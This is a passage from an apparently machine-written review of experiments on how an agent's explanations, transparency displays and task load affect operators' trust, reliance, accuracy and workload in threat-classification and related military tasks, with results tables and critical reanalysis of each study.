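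Acceptance rose significantly with the display, from 2.67 to 4.02, but all four acceptance questions were about the interface, such as whether it would help someone understand how the agent performs in different conditions. The display was designed to do that, so it had an obvious advantage. Participants' predictions are a better test of whether they understood what the agent had learned, and these were only slightly more accurate with the display. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a real improvement.

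Singh and colleagues tested understanding more directly, with 70 people recruited online. They trained agents to make coffee successfully in a simple video game with odd recipes. They kept each agent's training environment unchanged so that any later change would cause it problems, then moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants watched an agent fail or waste time in four scenarios and chose the cause from a list of four objects and a list of four verb phrases. Guessing would give the right combination one time in sixteen.

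All participants saw a video and four snapshots of the game. The explanation group also saw a picture beside each snapshot, showing what the world would have had to look like for the agent to act correctly. The pictures came from a reverse world model, a network that works back from the desired outcome to the situation that should have come before it.

| Change to the environment | Cause found with pictures | Cause found without |
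|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

Participants who saw the pictures also reported lower workload and significantly higher trust, and took no longer. The gain in accuracy is large, and it was measured from answers scored as right or wrong rather than from participants' sense of how well they understood. But the task resembled spotting the difference between two pictures, one of the actual world and one of the world the agent had learned to expect. Participants did not have to predict what the agent would do next or decide whether to follow its advice. The higher trust is also hard to interpret, since all participants had just watched the agents perform badly.

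None of these studies separates the effect of explaining what an agent has learned from the effect of explaining its reasoning. Druce and colleagues combined the training note with a graph, a written summary and altered boards. Singh and colleagues showed what their agents had learned to expect in training, but they compared this with no explanation, and the agents were no longer learning while people watched. The threat classification experiment that Wright and colleagues rescored has the closest design, because in one condition the agent gave its reasons and also what it had inferred from the participant. However, the trust difference they reported did not concern that addition.

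To isolate the effect of explaining what the agent has learned, an experimenter could have the ship agent change its policy halfway through the experiment. Every participant would get the same recommendations and reasons, but only half would read an explanation of what had changed. If the explanation worked, those participants would be quicker to stop checking for the old error and start catching the new one. The others would have to discover the change from the agent's mistakes, and would carry over habits from before the change.

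### Software that learns from the operator

In the Cognitive Shadow project, the software uses machine learning to find the pattern in an expert's past decisions, then recommends what that expert would normally do or points out a departure from it. It keeps adjusting to the user's feedback. A second model learns where the first tends to be wrong, so the software can estimate its own reliability.

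*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) reports baseline data for the project from 35 people, mostly students. Participants had no help from an agent, so the study did not test explanations. In each 12-minute scenario, they labelled 30 vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect. Each vessel had seven features, such as whether its identification broadcast was on, and the display marked suspicious features in red. Up to two red features meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect. The features changed twice during the scenario, so participants had to check vessels again.

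The researchers excluded four participants with unusually low scores. The rest classified about 81 per cent of vessels correctly. When they were wrong, they usually chose a label one level less threatening, calling an uncertain vessel "friendly" or a suspect one "uncertain". They failed to label 25 to 40 per cent of suspect vessels as suspect, depending on the scenario. When they did use that label, they were right at least 93 per cent of the time in the three main scenarios.

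These data are also meant to train the software. A model of a person's usual choices can outperform that person by leaving out occasional slips, but it will tend to copy consistent mistakes. Software trained only on these participants' choices would probably label too many suspect vessels "uncertain". An operator who makes the same mistake might then take the software's agreement as independent support. An explanation of the learned policy could expose this, for instance by showing that the software recommends "uncertain" for vessels with five red features because the operator often does.

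The next phase will add a recommendation for each vessel, and a third will add a confidence value. Comparing the two phases should show whether the confidence value helps people judge advice from software that has learned from human decisions. Neither phase, as described, includes an explanation of what the software has learned.

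## When explanations leave trust unchanged or lower it

Explanations raised trust in several of the experiments described so far, including Chan's ship classification task and Helldin's study of fighter pilots. In other experiments trust did not change, and in a few it fell. There are at least four possible reasons. People may judge an agent mainly by how often it is right. They may already have as much information as they can use. The added information may be unhelpful. Finally, the explanation may be false, or so persuasive that people follow bad advice without reporting any more trust.

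### Reliability and transparency in one experiment

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, varied both the agent's reliability and its transparency. Their 193 participants, students and members of the public, chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions, a task related to threat classification. A scripted agent recommended one vehicle for each mission. It worked properly on 90 per cent of missions for half the participants and on 65 per cent for the rest. On the other missions, it overlooked a hazard on a vehicle's route, such as a thunderstorm, or miscalculated the hazard's effect.

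Each participant used one of two displays. Both compared the vehicles' scores for travel time, fuel and risk of discovery. One also showed how the agent had reached each score, including which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

Trust averaged 3.14 out of 5 with the more reliable agent and 2.30 with the less reliable one. The difference in trust between the two displays was not significant. It was smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.1 points when calculated from the published spreads. The display's true effect on trust is therefore unlikely to exceed about 0.3 points, compared with the 0.84-point effect of reliability.

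The fuller display did reduce the time taken to make correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, and reported workload from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100.

Participants in this experiment had unusually good information about the agent's reliability. The researchers told them at the start that it was either "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable", and after every mission they learned whether it had recommended the right vehicle. After 120 rounds of feedback, a more detailed graph can do little to change anyone's opinion of how good the agent is. Naval operators, like Chan's participants, seldom get such feedback. Every display in the experiment also included an explanation, so the results show that more detail did not raise trust, but not whether having an explanation does.

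Gegoff and colleagues conclude from their accuracy results that the fuller display stopped people from rejecting good advice from the less reliable agent. Correct acceptance rose from 88 to 94 per cent overall, with most of the gain among people who had that agent. But the measure was stricter than usual, because participants had to choose the recommended vehicle and also state correctly whether the agent's information was accurate. Someone who accepted a good plan but misjudged the information behind it counted as a failure. The fuller display made errors in the information easier to see, so some of the gain may have come from people spotting those errors rather than accepting more good advice.

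The fuller display did not help participants reject more wrong advice. Those who had it rejected 76 per cent of wrong recommendations from the less reliable agent but only 65 per cent from the more reliable one, perhaps because they checked its advice less often. This comparison is shaky because the more reliable agent malfunctioned on only 12 missions, and its recommendation was still right on some of those.

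Transparency can affect trust even when reliability also varies. Gegoff and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that varied both, neither on threat classification. In one, people supervised a swarm of vehicles, and both transparency and reliability raised trust. In the other, people monitored a team of soldiers and an autonomous squad member, and only reliability affected trust. Explanations also greatly raised trust in Wang and colleagues' faulty reconnaissance robot, perhaps because they made it a more useful partner.

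### RoboLeader and the convoy

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether an agent can show an operator too much of its reasoning. Participants supervised a convoy of one crewed and two uninhabited vehicles. When the map showed a possible hazard ahead, such as dense fog or heavy traffic, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour. Sometimes a commander's message reported that the hazard had cleared, and the participant then had to reject the detour. Participants also watched the vehicles' cameras for threats, but their main decision was about routes, so this task too is only related to threat classification. The researchers fixed RoboLeader's suggestions in advance so that, over three missions, 12 were right and six were wrong.

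The first experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestion, the second also saw the reason for it, and the third saw the suggestion, the reason and the age of the information behind it (for example, one, four or six hours). These participants knew only about hazards on their current route. In the second experiment, another 60 people also saw hazards on the alternative route, and RoboLeader's reasons covered both routes and how it had weighed them.

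The percentages and d' values in the table are calculated from the average counts in the report. The trust score is the sum of 12 ratings and can range from 12 to 84.

| | Suggestion only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: hazards on one route** | | | |
| Right advice accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
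| Trust | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| **Experiment 2: hazards on both routes** | | | |
| Right advice accepted | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Trust | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, participants given the reason along with the suggestion accepted far less wrong advice than those given the suggestion alone. Chan's fuller explanations brought no such improvement. The reason in the first experiment probably named a hazard already on the map, so it may have prompted participants to check whether the commander had reported that hazard clear.

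When the researchers added the age of the information, most of the benefit of giving a reason disappeared. Trust was lowest in the group that saw the suggestion and the reason, which caught the most errors, and significantly higher in the group that also saw the age. The four-point drop in trust from the suggestion alone to the suggestion with a reason could be chance. RoboLeader performed equally well in all three groups, so the people who trusted it most had no better grounds to.

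Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong suggestion as complacency, but that interpretation is open to doubt in the first experiment because they had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. A participant who took an unnecessary detour made the wrong choice for the task but did not put the convoy in any obvious danger.

In the second experiment, RoboLeader's reasons did not significantly affect how often people accepted wrong suggestions, their overall performance or their trust. In a dissertation on the same two experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) reports that people with more information about their surroundings rejected more of the agent's suggestions, however much of its reasoning they saw. Judging by the table, they seem to have become more sceptical but no better at telling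 right suggestions from wrong ones. Among people who saw suggestions without reasons, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 54 to 17 per cent between the experiments, but acceptance of right ones also fell, from 93 to 69 per cent, and d' hardly changed.

People who saw the reason judged the advice less well in the second experiment than in the first. They had two routes to compare and longer messages to read, which may have made the decision harder. The experiments used different participants, and each group had only 20 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the explanation helped operators who had one route to consider but gave no measurable help to those who had two.

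### Which information helps

Participants in the first convoy experiment may have relapsed because adding the age of the information gave them too much to process. Wright and colleagues had predicted something like this, expecting too much reasoning to overwhelm people, but their workload scores do not fit that explanation well. Participants who saw the age reported less time pressure than those who saw only the reason (46 compared with 62 out of 100) and less frustration (34 compared with 49), although neither scale differed significantly across the three groups by the researchers' strict threshold. Those who saw the age may have felt less pressed and accepted more bad advice because they were checking less.

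The kind of information may matter more than the amount. Knowing that a report was six hours old could have helped, because a newer message from the commander should then take priority. But participants had to make that inference themselves, and the display did not show how quickly hazards usually cleared, so the report's age was hard to use in a decision. Wright and colleagues call such information ambiguous.

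The extra detail in Gegoff and colleagues' display was easier to use. Participants could tell that the agent had left out a thunderstorm if the storm lay across a vehicle's route on the map but its symbol was missing from the agent's graph. They did not have to estimate anything. Gegoff and colleagues think decisions became faster and workload fell because the display used icons and graphs, whereas earlier studies had mostly presented the agent's reasoning as text.

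Statements about uncertainty have had mixed results for a similar reason. The confidence labels in the 2024 experiment on choosing vehicles only made people more or less cautious, whereas the figure reported by Wang and colleagues' robot helped people find its errors. A number that closely tracks the agent's errors can help people more than a full account of its reasoning, but one that tracks them only loosely tends to make people more cautious in general.

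The convoy does not show that fuller displays generally stop helping, because they improved decisions in Mercado and colleagues' 2016 route-planning experiment.

### Truthful and random explanations

All the true reasons in Chan's experiment concerned real features of a ship. A working system may instead give a reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In a master's thesis, *Trust in automated decision making*, Papenmeier (2019) tested how people react to such reasons. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) is a shorter report of the same experiment, so the two do not count as separate evidence.

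The task was to label tweets as offensive or not offensive, which resembles threat classification in form but has much lower stakes. Papenmeier built three working classifiers, designed to differ greatly in accuracy. A neural network was right on 97 per cent of test tweets, a deliberately coarsened statistical model on 76 per cent, and a copy of the neural network trained with every label reversed on only 3 per cent.

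Each classifier came with one of three displays. The truthful explanation highlighted four words that had strongly influenced the classifier, the false one highlighted four random words, and the third display had no highlights. To check the truthful explanations, Papenmeier reran the classifier on only the four highlighted words from each tweet. It gave the same answer as before at least 97 per cent of the time. With four random words, it did so about three-quarters of the time, so the false explanations still carried some information about the classifier's answer, and the two kinds of explanation differed less than their names imply.

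Participants first labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same 15 with a classifier's help. The instructions described the second set only as very similar. Papenmeier analysed data from 286 people, about 30 for each combination of classifier and display, and measured trust with Körber's 19-item questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | Truthful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
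|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.68 | 2.68 | 3.00 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| 3% | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

None of the explanations raised trust above its level without an explanation. This is more surprising because one item in Körber's questionnaire should favour a display with explanations.

With the best classifier, even truthful highlights lowered trust. Without highlights, people saw only labels, nearly all of them correct. The highlights gave them something to disagree with, because the words a neural network relies on are not always the ones a person would choose. With the middling classifier, truthful highlights left trust unchanged and random ones lowered it. That classifier's accuracy of 76 per cent is close to that of the scripted agents in many of these experiments, so its results are the most relevant to them.

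Nothing rescued the worst classifier. Papenmeier had considered the possibility that any explanation at all would win people over, because in a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, people at a photocopier granted a small request about as readily for an empty reason as for a real one. The trust scores gave no sign of this. (Participants could have used the worst classifier very profitably by reversing all its answers. They did not notice that it was consistent, and rated it much less predictable than its accurate twin.)

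Papenmeier also counted how often participants abandoned their own correct label for the classifier's wrong one. With the best classifier, four of the 14 people who had the chance did so after seeing truthful highlights, compared with two of 17 with random highlights and one of 23 with none. If this pattern is real, the explanations made people report less trust but defer more to the classifier. Papenmeier suggests that people follow a plausible prompt without much thought while they work, and reflect on their trust only when answering a questionnaire about it. However, only seven people switched to the wrong label, so the pattern needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

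### A persuasive conversation

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap between trust and behaviour in a task much closer to threat classification. Their 57 participants, all with some experience of AI or machine learning, judged 20 alerts about possible attacks on drones. The alerts came from a working classifier that was about 81 per cent accurate in testing. The researchers picked 14 alerts that it had classified correctly and six that it had misclassified, some of them with high confidence.

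One group saw only the classifier's verdict. A second had a dashboard that charted which features influenced the verdict and how different values would have changed it. The third could ask questions in ordinary language, and Llama 3.1, a large language model, answered them in prose using the same analyses.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the classifier | 74% | 86% | 89% |
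| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Average trust was nearly the same with the dashboard (4.20) and the conversation (4.23). But when participants had started with the right answer and the classifier was wrong, they kept their answer 29 per cent of the time with the dashboard and only 11 per cent with the conversation.

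Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but most of the improvement could have come from people giving up their own judgement and agreeing with a classifier that was usually right in the test. Anyone who agreed with its every verdict would have scored 70 per cent. The conversation group did about as well as that, and the dashboard group only slightly better.

The explanations could mislead even when they were not false. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose makes it easy to accept a diagnosis and miss its uncertainty, whereas a dashboard keeps the raw values visible.

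The evidence against the conversation in particular is weak. The researchers tested for differences across all three groups but did not compare the dashboard and the conversation directly. Some of their test statistics also look too large for 57 people whose scores varied so widely. If each person contributed one score, the reported averages and spreads imply that the gap in self-reliance between the dashboard and the conversation is about one and a half standard errors, which could be due to chance. The drop from the verdict alone to the conversation is much larger, so it is the more reliable finding.

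### Results across many studies

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, on subjects from algorithmic bias to interface design. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this moderate, but it is small by the usual conventions. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability is associated with about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. In an experiment with two equal groups, one given explanations and one not, the same correlation would mean a difference in average trust of about 0.4 standard deviations.

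The narrow interval describes the average study and is little help in predicting the result of any particular one. Atf and Lewis also calculated the average assuming that all the studies measured the same true effect, which gave an interval less than half as wide. The difference in width reflects real differences among the studies' effects. A rough calculation that treats all 90 studies as equally large puts the true correlation in most settings between zero and 0.4. That range is compatible with a null result in one experiment and a clear increase in another.

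Atf and Lewis required each study to report statistics such as correlation coefficients and composite reliability, which are common in questionnaire research. If many of the studies asked the same people to rate how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it, people who liked the system would tend to give high ratings for both. The correlation would then overstate how much adding an explanation increases trust.

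Some studies outside defence show much larger effects. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), an experiment on loan decisions, average trust was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. Novices responded most to the presence of an explanation, while experts adjusted their trust to the quality of the system. Most of the experiments closest to threat classification used students, online workers or staff without operational experience, so they may exaggerate how much an explanation would sway a trained operator.

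Gegoff and colleagues, summarising earlier work on transparent agents, report that transparency typically improves how accurately people use advice, although some studies found no benefit and at least one found that it made people more likely to agree with the agent. But they describe the findings on trust as inconsistent.

### When trust should fall

Inconsistent effects on trust are a problem only if trust is supposed to rise, and good calibration sometimes requires it to fall.

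Consider an operator who receives the label "neutral" and can either accept it or spend time checking. Suppose that letting a hostile ship through costs M, that a check costs k and always reveals the truth, and that the label is right with probability p. If the operator accepts without checking, the average cost is (1 − p) × M. This is lower than the cost of a check only when:

p > 1 − k / M

If missing a hostile ship is ten times as bad as making a check, the operator should accept the agent's "neutral" label without checking only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. An operator who believes these labels are right 95 per cent of the time will skip the check. An explanation that shows the figure is closer to 70 per cent should lower that operator's trust enough to make them start checking.

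A fall in trust does not prove that an explanation worked. When Papenmeier attached random highlights to the middling classifier, people trusted it less even though its labels were as accurate as before. They were reacting to the faulty explanation. That reaction is reasonable, since a user cannot easily tell whether the classifier or the software explaining it produced the nonsense, but it could lead people to reject good advice. The convoy experiment offers better evidence of useful distrust, because the group with the lowest trust was also the best at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

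Experimenters can test whether explanations calibrate trust by giving people a good agent or a poor one, with or without explanations. If they do, explanations should widen the gap in trust between the two agents. The gap did not widen significantly in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, and it almost closed in Wang and colleagues' experiment, although people there became much better at spotting the faulty robot's errors. A single trust score could not show that they had learned which recommendations to doubt.

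## How task load changes the effect of explanations

An operator with one ship to classify has time to read the agent's reasons and check the ship's identification broadcast. With thirty ships waiting and twelve seconds for each, the same operator may have time to do only one of these. Most experiments on explanations keep the pace of work constant, so they cannot show whether an explanation that helps an unhurried operator also helps a busy one.

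### How load could help or hurt

Experimenters usually raise task load by adding tracks, shortening deadlines or giving participants a second task. Schulze and colleagues' maritime task gave participants an average of 24 seconds per vessel, and Chung and Yang added a tracking task to the search for threats.

Different kinds of task load affect the operator differently. With more tracks, the operator has to choose where to look and remember which ships to revisit. With a short deadline, the operator can give one ship full attention, but only briefly. A second task takes the operator's eyes off the display, so even a short explanation may go unread.

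A higher task load could make explanations less useful. Suppose an operator needs eight seconds to check the radar picture and the broadcast, and six seconds to read the agent's reasons. Both fit easily into 25 seconds but not into 12. An operator who skips the check will have read the agent's reasons for "suspect" without seeing the evidence against it.

Explanations could also be more useful under high load, because saving time matters most when time is short. If an operator can read an explanation in six seconds but would need 15 to find the same facts on several screens, the explanation saves nine seconds. Helldin's pilots were slower with the fullest display than with plain text, whereas Gegoff and colleagues' participants were faster with the more detailed graphs.

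A busy operator may instead ignore the explanation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* draws on theories of supervisory monitoring, in which people attend to information when they expect it to be useful. An operator who expects the agent to be right, and has other work to do, may accept the label without reading the explanation, in which case its wording would make no difference.

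### An interaction in numbers

Statisticians say there is an interaction when the effect of explanations depends on task load. In the invented results below, operators classify either 10 or 30 tracks in the same period, with and without explanations.

| | No explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tracks | 80% correct | 88% correct | 8 points |
| 30 tracks | 70% correct | 72% correct | 2 points |

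The interaction is the gain from explanations under high load minus the gain under low load, here two points minus eight, or minus six. The average gain is five points, so an experimenter who reported only the average would make explanations look worthwhile for busy operators, who gained only two points.

If busy operators had instead reached 84 per cent with explanations, their gain would have been 14 points and the interaction plus six, so explanations would have offset much of the effect of the extra load. If they had reached 78 per cent, the gain would have been eight points at both load levels, with no interaction. Explanations would still have helped, but the extra tracks would have lowered scores by ten points with or without them.

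Whether explanations and task load interact can depend on how performance is measured. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by eight percentage points in both conditions, from 80 to 88 per cent in the easy one and from 70 to 78 per cent in the hard one. This removes two-fifths of the errors in the easy condition but only about a quarter in the hard one. For an operator who accepts right advice as often as they reject wrong advice, sensitivity (d') rises by 0.67 in the easy condition and 0.50 in the hard one. A researcher could therefore find no interaction in percentage accuracy but a modest one in d'.

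An experiment can show whether task load changes the effect of explanations only if it sets at least two levels of load. Measuring workload at a single level shows only whether explanations make that task feel harder.

### Shorter deadlines

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants 25 seconds for each decision under low time pressure and 12 seconds under high. Participants did the same kind of vehicle-choice task that Gegoff and colleagues used, which is related to threat classification. The 12-second limit was tight, because Gegoff and colleagues' participants took longer than that on average to make a correct decision, even with the more detailed display.

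The short deadline made participants less accurate in using the advice and increased their workload. The more transparent display made them more accurate, and they trusted the agent more and found it more usable. But the display did not reduce the harm from the short deadline. If it had helped mainly by saving people time searching for information, it should have helped most when they had the least time, but there was no sign that it did.

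Tatasciore and Loft take this as a sign that time pressure can affect how people process a detailed display. That is plausible, but the short deadline may also have left participants less time to compare the vehicles, which they had to do whichever display they used. Eye tracking could help show whether they had stopped reading the agent's reasoning.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reports that participants in this experiment, and in one that Tatasciore and colleagues published in 2023, were more inclined to agree with the agent when the display was more transparent. They became better at telling right advice from wrong, but mostly because they accepted more of the right advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which the paper cites, more transparency made people worse at telling the two apart, and they rejected less of the wrong advice. These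 results are not reassuring for an operator who is short of time, because agreeing with the agent is also the quickest way through a queue of tracks.

### Busier traffic

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, varied the situation instead of the deadline. They asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The researchers created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The participants were experienced with ships, but the task was navigation and not threat classification.

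Displays with more information improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. But navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic also slowed them down, raised their workload and generally reduced their situation awareness, whichever display they had.

The one exception was that complex traffic did not impair the navigators' comprehension of the system's reasoning when the display was transparent enough. This is a helpful interaction, in which the explanation makes up for task load. It is not very surprising, because people can more easily answer questions about a system's reasoning when that reasoning is on the screen. It also does not show that the navigators would have made better decisions, since their task was to interpret the system, not to overrule it.

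The experiment nevertheless shows that busy traffic alone does not necessarily stop people from absorbing an explanation. But the explanation slowed them down, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care with transparent displays in time-critical work. Tatasciore and Loft's participants had only 12 seconds for each decision.

### Context for an unreliable aid

In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* (2014), Rovira and colleagues had seventeen participants do a planning task, redirecting surveillance assets at short notice under low or high demand. Participants worked without an aid, with an aid that recommended a plan, or with an aid that also showed contextual information, meaning the state of factors that affect the recommendation's reliability. For the ship agent, such a factor might be haze over the camera. The researchers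 set both aids to be right 80 per cent of the time.

Participants covered more of the area with a correct aid than manually, but performed worse when the aid was wrong. The contextual information reduced that loss. An operator who can see that conditions are bad for the agent has a reason to doubt it on that occasion, without following its reasoning.

The paper's abstract reports that the context reduced the harm from the aid's errors, but does not link that benefit to either level of demand. Psychologists might hope to find that context helps most when demand is high, but seventeen people are few for detecting such a difference. Testing for this interaction means comparing two uncertain gains, and there was an error for the context to expose on at most a fifth of trials.

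### When the robot asks questions

Communication from an agent can add to its operator's task load. Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, paired participants with a computer-simulated robot in a military search task. Participants also classified targets, which makes this one of the closer tasks to threat classification. The robot gave information either about its own decision making alone or also about its prediction of the participant's decision making. In some conditions, it also asked the participant for information.

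Participants found the robot that asked questions more likeable, more animate and more intelligent, but missed more targets when working with it. Answering its questions also reduced the number of targets they identified correctly, but only when the robot explained its own decisions and nothing else. It isn't clear why this didn't happen when the robot gave a fuller explanation. The fuller explanation may have made the questions easier to anticipate, or the difference may have arisen by chance.

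*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) used a similar task and varied the load. While a robot searched a building, 32 participants watched the street outside, identified passersby, including dangerous ones, and answered the robot's questions about them. Participants who told the robot that it had misjudged someone then chose a reason from a list, so the human also gave the agent explanations. One group worked with a robot that spoke in a precise, dominant, directive style, and the other with a friendlier, more tentative robot. Both groups had periods of high and low task load.

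Task load affected performance more than communication style did, although style had some effect on response time and workload. The design favoured that result because each person worked under both loads but with only one style. The researchers could compare each person's busy and quiet periods, but they had to compare styles across different people, which is less precise.

The result also depends on how far apart the researchers set the two loads, since a large enough increase in load would outweigh almost any change in wording. The experiment shows that a busy street can matter more than the robot's wording, but it doesn't show whether explanations help less on a busy street, because both groups saw the same panels showing the robot's goals and priorities. Testing that would require a group without those panels.

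### Workload at a single level of load

Many more studies measure workload than vary task load, and their workload results conflict. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), the route-planning experiment mentioned earlier, Mercado and colleagues found that transparency improved performance without increasing workload or response time. Two other military studies found that transparency made the work harder.

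Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, invented a fishing game to stand in for coordinating the crew of a US Navy patrol aircraft. The 45 participants gave spoken orders to two drones and monitored reports from three others. At the lowest level of transparency, a drone that could not drop its line reported only an error. At the middle level it named the type of error, and at the highest it gave the cause, such as running out of the right bait.

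The researchers had predicted that workload would fall as transparency rose, but participants became overwhelmed, and neither their fishing nor their situation awareness improved. The fuller displays gave the exact cause of a problem, which should save participants from having to work it out, but also details such as where each transmission came from, which they may have had to read past when nothing was wrong. A sea monster that jammed the drones at random added to the load, but the researchers did not compare games with and without it.

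Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on four simultaneous subtasks. Software estimated each pilot's workload, and the estimate determined when automation should take over a subtask. The display either showed or hid the automation's state and rationale, and the automation either took over by itself or waited for the pilot to agree. Every pilot worked under all four combinations.

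Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the transparent display, which showed the automation's rationale, increased workload (p = 0.002). Pilots using it were also worse at monitoring their systems, understanding the situation and projecting what would happen next. Transparency did not significantly raise trust (p = 0.098). Trust depended mainly on how the automation took over, and was higher when pilots could agree to the handover. The worst combination was a transparent display with automation that took over by itself.

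Vogl and colleagues measured workload from ratings, performance, heart signals and eye movements. In about 97 per cent of cases, a statistical analysis of these measures correctly identified which display a pilot was using. This may be because the effect on workload was very consistent, but some of the measures, particularly eye movements, may also have changed because there was more to look at.

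The pilots' results are almost the reverse of the navigators', who understood more with a fuller display and reported no extra workload. The navigators' job was to interpret the system, whereas the pilots had to run several subtasks and look away from them to read the rationale. That fits the argument that explanations help less when people are busy. But the participants, displays and measures also differed, and neither study gave the same display to people with one task and people with four.

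In *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, Lehman (2019) studied participants in a simulated surveillance task who could hand work over to an automated aid. They trusted a more reliable aid more, but the amount it explained affected neither their trust nor how often they handed over the task. Lehman suggests that the main task was too demanding for them to use the explanations, but this remains a guess because the study had no easier version of the task for comparison. Lehman also suggests that participants wanted to keep control, even when this meant they ran out of time, which would explain the result equally well.

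*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), a systematic review, reports that participants responded to proposals from the automation in only six (35 per cent) of the studies it covers. Threat classification requires this kind of response. Skipping an explanation might lead to a wrong decision when a person has to accept or reject a label, but it has little immediate consequence when they only monitor the agent.

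### Explanations on request

Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the rationale by default and showing it only on demand or in selected phases of a mission. Applying this recommendation to threat classification goes beyond their evidence, because their automation took over subtasks instead of recommending labels. The experiment therefore did not test how many wrong recommendations operators would accept with the rationale hidden.

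Letting operators ask for explanations also assumes they know when they need one. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) tested such a display in the vehicle-choice task, with 73 undergraduates in the first of two experiments. When participants could choose, they picked the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions. They picked it more often when they thought a mission was difficult, but not when a wrong decision carried more risk. When the fuller display was always on, participants decided faster but no more accurately.

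An operator who asks for reasons only on difficult tracks will save time, but may miss errors on tracks that look easy. The cable-repair ship is one such track, because "suspect" seems the obvious answer and the label gives a busy operator no cause to ask for reasons.

### Explaining before and after the task

Another way to spare a busy operator is to explain the agent at a quieter time. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, propose explaining the agent during training, pre-mission briefings and post-mission debriefings, as well as on the display. They argue that automated systems can act faster than people can read, that reading distracts from the task when load is high, and that fully occupied people have little capacity left to learn how an agent works.

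Barber and colleagues give the example of software that proposes ways to stop small hostile drones. Under some conditions it may act without asking, which can confuse operators who don't know those conditions. A briefing could explain the conditions in advance, and a debriefing could replay and explain an unexpected action. Barber and colleagues expect that as operators come to understand the software, they will need less explanation during the mission and can work with a less cluttered screen.

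A briefing on the ship agent could explain that the agent never receives identification broadcasts. A debriefing could go through the tracks it got wrong and show that the broadcast would have identified each one. This would also give operators feedback they seldom get while they work.

Barber and colleagues reported no results, but they proposed an experiment with six groups. The table shows when each group would get explanations.

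| Group | Training | Briefing | During the task | Debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | No | No |

Comparing group 5 with each of groups 1 to 4 would show what people lose when one phase lacks explanations. Group 3 matters most for busy operators because its members get all their explanations away from the screen. If they did as well as group 5, the on-screen explanations would be adding nothing.

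No group gets explanations only during the task, so the researchers could not directly compare their proposal with the way most experiments provide explanations. The design also does not vary task load. If their argument is right, group 3 should do relatively better as the work gets busier, but testing that would require each group to work at two levels of load.

Barber and colleagues also point out that the operator needs to know what the agent is doing and how far it has got, so withholding this information would spoil the task. They therefore suggest varying the explanations of how the agent reaches its decisions, because people can carry out the task without them.

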